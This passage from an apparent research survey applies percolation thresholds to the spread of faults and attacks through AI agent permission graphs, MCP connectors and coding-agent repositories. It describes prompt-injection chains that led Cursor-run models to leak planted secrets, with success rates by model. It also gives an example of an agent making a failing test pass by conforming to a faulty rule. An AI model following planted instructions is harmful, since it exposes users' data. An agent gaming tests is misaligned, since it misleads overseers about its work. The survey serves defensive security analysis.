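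Parisel illustrates the method with ten invented agents and a θ of 0.219, the score for a highly sensitive connection between finance and engineering. One agent writes supporting evidence to a queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to approve the first agent's request. The graph has an arrow from the first agent to the second, and the analysis flags that the requester can influence the decision. The approver also writes to a queue that the requester reads, but that connection scores 0.014, below θ, so the graph omits it.

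An attacker who hijacked the approver could still use the omitted route. A low score means the agents' permissions are close together in the hierarchy, not that little can pass between them. A company would have to set θ to zero to count everything reachable through meetings. A higher value leaves fewer arrows to review, but it can omit an arrow from a path that works in practice. Parisel invented the company, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not how often such combinations occur or how many warnings would be useful.

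### Calculating the effect of one connector

Microsoft describes a typical case of permission growth in which a team gives an agent read-only access to find problems, later wants it to fix them too, and grants broader access than the task needs. Microsoft recommends analysing permissions in combination and reapproving them when an agent's work changes materially. Parisel's procedure likewise recalculates the graph whenever permissions change.

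A company can also do the calculation before making the change, as Harrison and colleagues suggested in 1976 for a user about to give away a right. The user would add the right to a copy of the table, leave out everyone trusted not to pass it on, and check whether the right could still spread. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm for networks of computers that have each passed a separate security review. It checks whether an attacker could use the links between them to move data improperly without defeating any computer rated secure enough to prevent it.

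Calculating how much a new arrow from X to Y increases reach takes two searches. One finds every node that can reach X, including X itself, and the other finds every node that Y can reach, including Y itself. After the arrow is added, every node in the first group has a path to every node in the second. The increase in reach is the number of these pairs that had no path before.

The company with five separate teams shows how much this can add to a count of links. Each team's ten agents and six systems can all reach each other, so the company has 5 × 16 × 15 = 1,200 ordered pairs in which the first node can reach the second. Suppose an agent in team A requests another connector.

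| Proposed connector | New pairs | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A system nobody uses yet, read and write | 32 | 1,232 |
| One of team B's systems, read only | 256 | 1,456 |
| One of team B's systems, read and write | 512 | 1,712 |

The branching ratio from the percolation formula is 45.0 before the request. Connecting the unused system would raise it to 45.1, and read-and-write access to team B's system would raise it to 45.4, although the second connector adds 16 times as many pairs as the first. If the company joined the remaining teams in the same way, the total would reach 6,320 pairs after four connectors, and every agent and system in use could reach every other. The company could calculate the size of each jump before approving the connector.

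The same calculation shows which connector to cut. Once teams A and B are joined, cutting the connector between them eliminates 512 pairs. Cutting any one of the other 300 eliminates none, because every agent and system has other routes within its team. If the agent needs team B's data, making the connector read-only would still eliminate half of the 512.

Some companies would need to adapt the calculation. If a step requires several permissions at once, the calculation has to apply the rules of an attack graph. If agents can pass on rights, it has to include the changes they could make to permissions. If links work only some of the time, a simulation on the actual graph can estimate how far an attack would get.

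### When a threshold is still useful

Exact reach is the better forecast for a single organisation with a complete graph, but completing the graph can take a lot of work. The data for Heat-ray came from three collection systems that had taken several person-years to build, and even these could miss recent changes to administrative rights. A missing arrow could be the only one joining two teams, and the calculation would not reveal the omission. An estimate based on the average number of links is less sensitive to a few omissions, but the five teams show that it can be wrong even when every link is counted correctly.

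A threshold is more useful while a network is being planned and has no connectors to trace. For 50 agents and 1,000 systems, the random-network formula suggests a limit of four connectors per agent. The formula assumes random placement, so a company could start with that limit and calculate exact reach as it assigns the connectors.

A threshold can also add information when exact reach already includes almost everything, as in the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied. Adding a link there would barely change the reach, but a small rise in the probability of crossing each link could determine whether an attack dies out or keeps spreading.

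For agents that work across several companies, assembling the full graph may be impossible because no company can see all the others' permissions. A statistical estimate may then be the only option, and it would have to start from the number of tools and connectors agents typically have.

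## Surveys of agent tools and connectors

Applying a percolation formula to a company's agents requires knowing how many systems each agent connects to, how much that number varies between agents, and which connections can write as well as read. Researchers have mostly counted the tools and connectors listed in public catalogues. These counts supply some of the inputs, but they are weaker evidence than records of what companies use.

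### Tools on offer and tools downloaded

Stein's collection has 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers, an average of nine per server. Stein found 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, then used a language model to remove documentation and unrelated code, which left about a quarter of them.

Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from two sites that distribute software packages, to see which tools people wanted. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, which work in open-ended environments such as a web browser, grew from 41% to 50%. They make up only 14% of published tools, so counting published tools would understate their use.

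The shift towards action tools raises the branching ratio if the agents that write also read from many sources. General-purpose tools are harder to place in a permission graph. A calendar tool connects an agent to one calendar, but a browser tool can connect it to every website where the user is logged in. A single tool can therefore turn an agent into a hub. The number of links depends on the user's accounts, which no catalogue lists.

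Downloads are a rough measure of use. A system that reinstalls a server for every test adds to the count each time, while a server that somebody installs once and uses for a year counts once. Stein also had to treat each download as one use of every tool on the server. The figures exclude the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude, and servers for software development and IT account for 90% of the downloads. The figures therefore probably reflect programmers' experiments better than office use.

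The number of MCP servers depends on what is counted. The *mcp registry census* found 25,423 entries on 28 August 2026 in the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server, but did not check whether the servers worked. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a scan that had detected more than 21,000 servers on the public Internet by May. Padilla contacted up to 4,110 addresses in each of four rounds in July and confirmed 640 working servers.

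### Connectors that change after approval

A connector can change after a company has approved it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* gives the most detailed count of changes, covering mid-May to the end of June 2026. PromptArmor sells software that monitors connectors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they change.

PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, of which 931 (37%) changed. Their makers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live, and 21 read-only connectors gained tools that create, edit or delete content. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, including tools for creating channels and inviting people. The two directories together held 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so PromptArmor probably tracked many of the 2,517 for less than six weeks, and the share that changes over a full six weeks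 may be higher.

These changes alter a permission graph without anyone at the company adding a link. In the office example, a chat connector that could only read might gain a tool for posting, and a stranger's email could then reach the customer records. This would happen only if the connector was read-only because its maker offered no tool for writing, since a block set by an administrator should still hold.

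Drift could in principle push a company over a percolation threshold. In the company with 50 agents and 1,000 systems, where each agent reads from four systems and writes to four others, the branching ratio is 0.8 if every link works. If a third of the read-only connectors gained write tools, the ratio would reach one, even though the company had added no connectors.

In PromptArmor's figures, roughly half of all connectors had no write tool, and 21 of these, between 1% and 2%, gained one. This suggests that, at that pace, it would take about three years for a third of them to gain one. But some of the best-known connectors changed much more than most, and companies are more likely to use those.

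Entries in the official MCP registry seem to change more slowly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters never changed during the period, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

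Because the same servers tend to change repeatedly, daily rates are a misleading guide to how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change affected a random server, 36% of servers would change within a month, three times the share Bharti measured. A company that used a daily rate to estimate the drift in its own permission graph could overestimate it for the same reason.

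*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) gives a much higher figure for the same registry. Of the servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed what they advertised, and 41% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers while the description or destination changed. The figure is higher than Bharti's largely because it counts only servers with more than one version. Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers are 21% of the whole registry, which is close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data.

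Kraishan also found 370 servers that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves are probably routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify clients that already use the server. In a permission graph, the arrow to such a server would look the same but lead to a different host.

Neither Bharti nor Kraishan could see changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour instead, sending requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks and comparing the responses with earlier ones. Seven tools responded differently even though the researchers kept the software version the same. The sample is small, and a different response does not always mean a different permission.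 Still, a crossing probability that a company measured for a tool might not hold a few months later, and no catalogue would show why.

Some links disappear. Padilla confirmed 464 running servers in one round, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without review, but some of the servers may only have been down temporarily. In Bharti's registry data, 885 entries went missing at least once, and all but 133 were back at the end.

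### Connectors that call another AI service

Some connectors pass requests to a second AI service that the user doesn't see. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* (2026) reviewed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and flagged 386 tools in 189 connectors as very likely to call another AI service. These counts are based on judgements about what the tools probably do, not on records of calls.

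Many of the flagged tools generate images or text, search documents by meaning, or summarise them. Tools in Box's connector, for example, use Box's own AI to answer questions about a file. Zoom's connector accepts meeting searches in ordinary language, and Zoom may send the query to any of twelve outside companies.

A permission graph would need an extra node for each of these services, because prompt injection can affect the second model too. The second model could either reduce or increase spread. If it summarises a document before the agent sees it, a hidden instruction is less likely to reach the agent, because the summary may leave it out. But the second model may follow the instruction itself and return a false summary, which the agent has little basis for rejecting.

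Hidden calls can also create common causes of failure, even for a company with a backup model provider. If connectors used with both providers rely on the same third provider, an outage there would disable those connectors for all the agents, and the company might not be able to tell why from its list of suppliers.

### Three abilities in one agent

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, send data out, and take in outside text, which can carry the attacker's instructions. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (September 2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues counted how many MCP servers provide each of these abilities.

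The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two hosting platforms and a public list. A language model picked out candidate tools from their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its choices. The researchers then ran the candidates in Cursor, an AI code editor, to see whether they worked as described. Where possible, they planted fake secrets to test whether a tool could read or send them.

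These tests confirmed that 128 servers can bring in outside text, 155 can read private data and 96 can send data out. Only two servers can do all three, so the danger comes mostly from combining servers. The share of servers with each capability gives a simple estimate of how often a combination would have all three by chance.

Suppose an agent's owner picks k of these servers at random, and no server has more than one ability. The chance that none of them can bring in outside text is (1 − 128/1360)^k, or 0.906^k, and the other two abilities work the same way. The chance of having all three is one minus the chances of missing each ability. This subtracts the cases that miss two abilities twice, so they have to be added back, and a last term corrects for the cases that miss all three:

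P = 1 − (0.906^k + 0.886^k + 0.929^k) + (0.792^k + 0.835^k + 0.815^k) − 0.721^k

| Servers connected to the agent | Chance of having all three abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 40 | 92% |

Nine servers have more than one ability. Including them raises the result for five servers to 4.4% and changes the results for ten and twenty servers by about a percentage point or less.

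The chance rises steeply between five and twenty servers because servers combine within one agent, much as collectible cards complete a set of three. With few servers, the chance grows roughly with the number of ways to pick three of them. No single added server raises it by more than 4.3 percentage points. A security team might mistake the steep rise for a percolation threshold, but such a threshold becomes sharper in a larger network, and this curve stays the same however many agents the company has.

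The rise also lacks the feedback that makes reach jump when rules require two permissions. An agent with all three abilities lets an attacker take data out, but in this calculation it gains no further abilities that could complete other combinations.

The weakest assumption is that people choose servers at random. An assistant that looks things up on the web, reads files and sends email needs three servers, which together always provide all three abilities, while three servers chosen at random do so only 0.5% of the time. Choices can also lower the risk, since an agent connected to ten databases may read a lot of private data but be unable to send any of it out. Popularity also matters, because people install a few servers far more often than the rest.

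The measured shares are probably too low. About 30% of the servers required hard-to-get accounts with outside services, and others needed complicated software or did not run reliably, so the tests could not confirm everything these servers can do. If the true shares were twice as high, an agent with ten random servers would have all three abilities 61% of the time instead of 20%.

### From an available path to a successful attack

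An attack can fail even when all three abilities are present. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each, nine with tools from different servers and one with tools from a single server that handles Microsoft mail. They planted instructions in content that the first tool would fetch, such as a web page, and gave Cursor an ordinary request to read that content. They counted a trial as successful if private data reached the chosen destination.

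Nine of the ten chains worked at least once in ten trials, but the success rate over all 100 trials was 36%, and individual chains succeeded between zero and eight times. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to use tools together when they have little to do with each other. Crossing probabilities may therefore depend on the combination of tools as well as on each link.

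The choice of model made a bigger difference. In a second experiment with one chain, five applications and three styles of malicious instruction, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the exact rates are out of date. The rates also measure data theft rather than the spread of an attack.

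Zhao and colleagues set Cursor to run tools without asking the user. Many applications work this way by design. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 91% log at least part of what happens, but only 37% wait for approval before running a tool. Logs help people investigate afterwards but don't lower the crossing probability. The figures count applications, not users, so they don't show how many people work without approvals.

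Other researchers have since looked for paths that a server's makers did not intend. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, traced data through the code of 15,452 servers in both directions. Text from a request may reach a sensitive operation. In one known flaw, input for a version-control tool could reach a function that runs commands on the server's computer. In the other direction, untrusted or private content may return to the model.

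Their program flagged 549 groups of possible flaws, and manual review confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers, or 0.6% of those examined. That share is far below the 27% of servers in which Zhao and colleagues found at least one of the three abilities, because most tools that fetch a page or send an email work as intended. A permission graph drawn from settings would leave out unintended paths.

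Such a graph can also omit outsiders. Padilla tested 414 of the running servers and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Some of these may use another kind of key or be open on purpose. If a server has no access check, anyone on the Internet can call its tools, so the graph needs an arrow from every outsider to the systems behind that server.

Kraishan's estimate of unprotected servers is much lower than Padilla's, at 6.8%. It comes from scanning the source code of 14,353 registry servers for settings that expose them to a network without authentication, and it is corrected for false alarms. Padilla started with servers already on the public Internet, while many in the registry run only on a user's own computer. Neither percentage would be a good guess for a company that doesn't know how its servers run.

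### Which organisations connected what

Catalogues list what people could connect, but not which organisation gave which agent access to which systems. The degree distribution of deployed permission graphs (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on) is therefore unknown.

The average number of connectors per agent would not be enough to calculate the branching ratio. Suppose the company with 50 agents and 1,000 systems has an average of five read-and-write connectors per agent. If every agent has exactly five, the branching ratio is 1.0. If 45 agents have three each and the other five have 23 each, the average is still five but the ratio is 2.8, the same as if every agent had eight. Either distribution could come from the same catalogue of connectors.

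*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that earlier datasets do not track how code projects adopt MCP over time. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) have since partly filled this gap in *MCP-Eco* by linking servers to the projects that connect to them. They searched public code for the configuration files in which developers list the MCP servers an agent should use. They matched 5,975 of the 9,200 entries in these files to known servers, which gave 5,138 distinct pairs of a project and a server.

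These pairs could replace the random choice in the coverage example. A researcher could count how many servers each project lists, look up which of the three abilities those servers provide, and compare the result with the 3%, 20% and 59% above. Tounoussi and colleagues suggest studying which servers appear together but have not published such an analysis.

The dataset covers only public code, and a company's internal agents may look quite different. An entry shows that somebody configured a server, but not whether an agent used it. Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured how often their matches are correct. Another 35% of the entries have no match, and some of these may be servers that companies wrote for themselves, which could be the closest to their private systems.

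Even perfect matches would not be enough to calculate the branching ratio. Two projects that list the same mail server usually connect to different mailboxes, so sharing the software doesn't let anything pass between them. A permission graph needs nodes for the mailbox and every agent that can read it or write to it, but a configuration file often doesn't identify the mailbox. The pairs are better suited to studying common-cause failures, such as a faulty update that reaches every project using the same server.

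## A threshold computed from coding agents' records

Configuration files rarely show whether two agents share a mailbox, but code repositories record which agents worked on the same file. Russo used these records to calculate percolation thresholds for public software projects. Russo's study comes closest to measuring a threshold in agents' everyday work, but it measures how the agents' work overlaps, not how often a fault spreads from one piece of work to another.

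### How a fault passes between code changes

A repository holds a software project's code. A coding agent edits its own copy, called a branch, and then proposes the edits as a pull request, or change. The change stays open until a person or program merges it into the main version or rejects it.

In Russo's graph, each node is a change made by an agent. Two changes are linked if they contend, meaning that they are open at the same time and modify the same file. A fault needs two more steps to cross that link. The agent working on the second change must first encounter the faulty code (exposure), for example by updating its branch after the first change merges. It must then build the fault into its own work (incorporation).

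In Russo's example, one agent's change includes a billing-period rule that leaves out the last day, and the agent's tests miss the error. After the change merges, a second agent updates its branch, and one of its own tests fails. The test is right, but the agent gets it to pass by matching its work to the faulty rule. If somebody later corrects the original rule, the second change will still contain the error. The crossing probability is the chance that all this happens along a given link and that the project's checks miss it.

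A permission graph of the same repository would connect every agent to every other, because an agent that can edit one file can usually edit them all. Contention links show only where two pieces of work overlapped. The method could also be used for other agents. For example, a company could link two office tasks whenever agents work on the same customer's record in the same hour. But Russo's numbers would not apply there, because they depend on how people divide up work on code.

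Agents can also influence each other by commenting on each other's changes. Russo counted 4,674 of these comments and 42,600 contending pairs, a ratio of 0.11. Under the study's rule, a ratio below 0.1 would have supported the assumption that coding agents interact mainly through shared code, so this result slightly weakens that assumption.

### Why the pooled threshold is misleading

The records come from a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan compiled from GitHub, a site where programmers share code (*AIDev*, 2026). It covers changes made by five coding-agent products in repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they reflect agents now well out of date. Russo's corpus contains 33,105 of these changes, in 2,731 repositories.

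On average, a change contends with 2.574 others, but the variance is 272.79. The formula for the mean excess degree needs the average squared degree, which is the variance plus the square of the mean:

⟨k²⟩ = 272.79 + 2.574² = 279.42

mean excess degree = (279.42 − 2.574) / 2.574 = 107.6

threshold crossing probability = 1 / 107.6 = 0.93%

If the same number of links were spread at random, the mean excess degree would be 2.574 and the threshold 39%. The difference comes from a few changes that contend with many others.

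Changes in different repositories share no files and so have no links between them, which means that a fault crossing one link in a hundred can't spread through agents' work across GitHub. The 0.93% figure describes a mixture of separate graphs and is not the threshold of any one of them. The most crowded repositories affect it most because they have most of the links.

The most contended repository has a mean excess degree of 283, which gives a threshold of 0.35%. The median threshold among all repositories that have one is 56%. With a crossing probability of 10%, the branching ratio would be 28 in the most contended repository and 0.18 in a repository with the median threshold. The pooled figure gives a ratio of 11, which matches neither repository. A company that averaged over departments with no shared systems would likewise get a figure that didn't match its individual departments.

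### Thirteen crowded repositories

Only 472 of the 2,731 repositories have enough contention for the formula to give a threshold. About 59% of the repositories contain no more than two agent changes, so a fault there could cross one link at most. Only thirteen repositories have thresholds below 5%, but they contain 42.5% of all the changes.

The low thresholds may also reflect how people used one product in early and mid-2025 more than how coding agents behave in general. That product made 65.8% of the changes in the corpus and 95.9% of those in the thirteen repositories. It is almost certainly OpenAI Codex, because Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, count 21,799 Codex changes in the same dataset, which would be 65.8% of Russo's corpus, and fewer than 5,000 for any other product.

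Xu and colleagues also found 580,913 pairs of agent changes that were open at the same time in the same repository. Only 0.5% of the pairs involved two different products. Russo's contending pairs amount to about 7% of that total, so most pairs of simultaneous changes don't touch a common file.

When Xu and colleagues tried to merge a sample of 716 pairs, 20% of same-product pairs and 42% of mixed pairs conflicted. A conflict differs from a fault crossing a link because the merging software reports a conflict and stops, whereas the error in the billing example would merge without a warning. Nobody appears to have repeated Russo's threshold calculation independently.

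The thresholds also depend heavily on which files count. About 45% of the contention links involve no program code, only files such as documentation and settings. In the most contended repository, 96% of contention is over documentation and the files that control automated testing. Two agents that edit the same list of release notes are unlikely to pass on a programming error that way. If only program code counts, the pooled threshold rises from 0.93% to 3.9%, and the most contended repository's threshold rises from 0.35% to 4%. Ten of the thirteen repositories stay below 5%.

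Leaving out links lowered the calculated threshold in 40 repositories. In a small example from Russo, four changes all contend with each other and two more have no links, which gives a threshold of 50%. Adding a link between those two can only increase how far a fault might travel, yet the threshold rises to 58%. This happens because the new link leads to changes with no onward links, which lowers the mean excess degree.

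A company that used a threshold to judge a new connector could add the connector, recalculate and find that its system appeared safer. Calculating reach directly avoids this mistake, because adding an arrow never reduces the number of nodes that any node can reach.

The threshold contains information that simpler counts lack. Among the 127 repositories with a threshold and at least thirty changes, the mean excess degree has a rank correlation of 0.29 with the number of changes. Its correlation with the average number of contention links per change is 0.89, but ranking all the repositories by that average would put only six of the thirteen crowded ones in the top thirteen. Nobody has tested whether the extra information helps predict faults.

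Russo also predicts that the range of harmless crossing probabilities shrinks as repositories grow. Whether it does depends on how common extremely contended changes are. If their numbers follow a power law with an exponent below three, the threshold falls towards zero as the graph grows, and if the exponent is above three, it levels off. The estimated exponent is 2.12, but it comes from only 155 changes in 18 repositories, and resampling whole repositories gives values from 1.69 to 3.87. With program code alone, the estimate is 3.06. The data are therefore too uncertain to show whether the threshold would almost disappear in larger repositories.

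### Simulations of the formula

To check the formula, Russo simulated how faults spread on artificial graphs, using 68 combinations of type and size. The simulated threshold was higher than the calculated one in every combination. On graphs built to match the corpus's numbers of files per change and changes per file, the gap was 45% with 1,000 changes, 21% with 30,000 and 14% with 100,000.

Clustering may be one reason, because all the changes that touch a file form a fully linked group. Russo didn't isolate the effect of clustering, and part of the gap may also come from the method. The method recovered known thresholds to within 2% on evenly linked random graphs, but missed its 5% accuracy target on one type of graph with large hubs.

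The artificial graphs link any two changes that share a file, regardless of when or in which repository they were made. Their changes average between 37 and 96 links each, compared with 2.6 in the real corpus. The gap is therefore not evidence that a real repository can tolerate a crossing probability 14% to 21% above its calculated threshold.

The formula can also overestimate the threshold and so understate the risk. Suppose a tenth of the changes form a core, each linked at random to three others in the core, and the rest form isolated pairs. The mean excess degree of the whole graph is 0.5, so the formula gives a threshold of 200%, which implies that faults can't spread widely. But the mean excess degree within the core is two, so if the core is large, a fault that starts there can spread through much of it once the crossing probability exceeds 50%.

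### Changes that are open for a short time

The graph also omits the order of events, which can affect how far a fault spreads even among three changes. Suppose A is open on days 0 to 2, B on days 1 to 4 and C on days 3 to 5, and all of them touch the same file. A fault passes from one change to another only if the first merges while the second is open. If a fault has a 50% chance of crossing each link, one that starts in A affects 1.75 changes on average, including A itself. A fault that starts in C affects only C, because A and B have closed by the time C merges, yet the graph and its threshold are the same in both cases.

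The most contended repository in the corpus has a mean excess degree of 283, although no repository ever had more than 139 agent changes open at once. The degree can exceed that number because the graph includes links from seven months, and a change that stays open can contend with many others that open and close in that time. When a change merges, it can expose at most the 138 others open at that moment. If faults spread only in this way, the threshold cannot be below 1/138, or 0.72%, which is about twice the calculated figure.

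A graph of 139 nodes is also too small for a sharp transition. If its links were random and fairly evenly distributed, the transition would spread over a range around the threshold about a fifth as wide as the mean degree.

### The missing crossing probability

A repository with a threshold of 5% might be safe if its crossing probability is 1%, or in serious trouble if it is 20%. Russo tried to measure the crossing probability in a pilot with 20 pairs of contending changes. The plan was to plant a fault in the code that the first change had modified, apply the second change and see whether the project's tests caught the fault. None of the pairs gave a usable measurement.

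| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Repository had disappeared, or the file no longer matched | 3 |
| The two changes could not be combined | 3 |
| No suitable place to plant a fault | 7 |
| The planted fault collided with the second change | 3 |
| Tests failed even without the fault | 2 |
| No tests to run | 2 |
| Usable measurement | 0 |

This doesn't mean that faults rarely cross. Even a successful trial would have missed part of the process, because the second change was fixed code from the records, whereas the fault in the billing example spread because an agent reacted to a failing test. Russo has designed but not run a follow-up in which live agents update their branches onto faulty code, with 120 trials per agent and condition. It would estimate incorporation in constructed projects, which may differ from incorporation in real ones. The model's central prediction, that faults start to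 spread widely once the crossing probability passes the threshold, therefore remains untested.

The closest measured evidence is about successive code changes. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task from two starting points, one with earlier changes by human developers and the other with the agent's own earlier changes. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks. Agents solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from such code than when they started from the developers' code. In one case, an agent failed because it reused its own faulty method of splitting text into lines.

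The 7.6% figure is at best a rough proxy for the crossing probability, because the changes were never open together and an agent can fail a task without copying the fault it inherited. If it were the crossing probability, faults would spread in the thirteen crowded repositories and die out in a typical one. The more useful result may be that the disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task. This suggests that rerunning old tests before each merge would block much of the spread, at least for faults those tests can detect.

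### Overloaded reviewers

Faults could also rise suddenly without spreading from change to change. The paper's first version, *More Is Different* (April 2026), predicted that reliability would drop abruptly somewhere between one and three agents per human engineer, because reviewers would no longer have time to understand what the agents were doing. Russo's revised paper instead explains a threshold through contention and treats overloaded reviewers as the rival explanation.

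An overload can look much like a percolation threshold. In a standard queue model, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is the review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If the reviewer is busy 45% of the time, a change takes an average of 1.8 review times, and doubling the work raises this to ten. If the reviewer then starts to skim, many more faults get through, but each arises separately. This is a common-cause failure, and removing contention between changes would not prevent it.

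An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying contention and review load independently. The same reviewers would receive the same number of changes, either distributed across many files or concentrated in a few. If contention matters, more faults should spread when the changes share files. If only overload matters, sharing files should have no effect, but halving the number of reviewers should have one. The experimenters would also need to trace each fault to its origin, because a fault that spreads leaves copies of itself in several changes, while overload leaves unrelated errors.

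Existing records are less suitable because the two causes tend to occur together. Slow reviewers keep changes open longer, so more changes overlap. Larger changes take longer to review and, according to *AgenticFlict* (2026), conflict more often with other work.

Reviewers seem to be under strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double their output with AI. The load per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

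Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. This counts against a simple version of the overload explanation, in which twice the load soon leads to many more faults. There is also no sign that faults spread widely through contention. However, reverts and fixes are crude measures, and the AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human reviewers. He and colleagues don't report how many changes touched the same files, so we can't tell whether contention rose too.

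Many public repositories have hardly any review, so their reviewers are unlikely to be overloaded. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that only 24% of the agent changes in the same public dataset received a formal review, and that more than half of the merged agent changes were merged within six minutes. These repositories could provide a useful comparison, because if copied faults became more common with contention where nobody reviewed the changes, overloaded reviewers could not be the cause.

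## Experiments on spread between agents

Russo's pilot gave no usable measurement of the crossing probability. It is easier to measure in laboratory experiments, because the researchers build the network, plant one false claim or malicious instruction and record every message. They can also look for a threshold by adding links and changing nothing else.

### Adding links between six agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, linked six copies of the model grok-4.3 in a ring, so that each could message two others. They then added links until each agent had four, and finally linked all six to each other. The agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. For every question and network, one agent reported the wrong answer, and the researchers counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. For 12 of the questions,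 they let the error spread until it stopped.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that accepted the error, on average | Share of exposed neighbours that accepted it | Share of the other five agents that ever accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The average number of neighbours affected rises above one between two and four links per agent, but the error never spread widely. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the prompt stated that a neighbour's report was 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever had the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure if the two were equal. Only the two agents with sources below 80% could therefore accept the error. This design fixed the crossing probability at one third, and with four links per agent the error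 already reached every agent that could accept it. The experiment confirms that extra links expose more neighbours, but it could not have found a threshold.

Links can spread errors, but they also help agents correct each other, and Niu and colleagues calculated when these two effects conflict. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It then needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Suppose also that an agent with an error exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before somebody corrects the error, and that a third of exposures succeed. Each link then adds 0.04 to the branching ratio, which is 0.64 at 16 links and reaches the threshold of one at 25. An agent with 16 to 24 links is therefore accurate enough and still below the threshold. If more than 52% of exposures succeed, no number of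 links meets both conditions.

Voting this way relies on agents making independent mistakes. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so extra neighbours would probably help less than they would if the mistakes were independent.

The researchers also ran 21,000 simulations of the spread on 32-node networks, without a language model. When a third of exposures succeeded, the outbreak affected at least seven nodes in 4.6% of runs at a branching ratio of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20. The risk rose gradually, as expected in such a small network.

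### When extra links make no difference

These calculations assume that the amount an agent sends over each link doesn't depend on how many links it has. Suppose instead that an agent with an error sends six messages before somebody corrects it, each to a different agent and each with a one in three chance of passing on the error. It then affects two others on average, whether it has six possible recipients or sixty. Niu and colleagues proved that in any network where every sender divides the same total among its recipients, the branching ratio is that total times the chance of passing on the error, regardless of the density of links. Newman's hubs were harmless for the same reason when their crossing probability fell with their number of links.

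Density can still affect the chance of a large outbreak. In simulations where the branching ratio was 1.2 at every density, that chance varied between 16% and 28%.

A new connector therefore raises the branching ratio only if the agent uses it in addition to the others. The permission graph doesn't show whether the agent does so, and a company would need usage records to find out.

### Errors in ready-made agent teams

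In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for making several agents work together. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in teams that included a reviewer.

Their model differs from percolation because links get more than one try. In each round, every neighbour that has adopted the error has a probability β of passing it on, and an agent that has adopted it has a probability δ of dropping it. The error grows at first if

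β × ρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who receives whose messages. Spread only has to outpace correction, which is a much lower bar than affecting more than one new agent with a single try per link.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the observed curves. The fitted β was 37% where all agents message each other, 67% with a supervisor in the middle and 92% in a layered chain, while δ was never above 2.5%. In a team of five that all message each other, ρ is four, so a δ of 2.5% would put the threshold for β at 0.6%. The fitted β of 37% is about 60 times as high. Teams so far above the threshold can't be used to test whether the formula puts it in the right place.

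The formula also fails for a one-way chain. The eigenvalue ρ is zero there, so the formula predicts no growth, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. The planted notice spread this way, one agent at a time, in the frameworks that work as chains. The eigenvalue describes growth that could continue indefinitely, which requires a loop, but a company with ten agents in a row would care more about whether the error reaches the tenth. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

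In two frameworks with a central supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it first.

### Instructions that copy themselves

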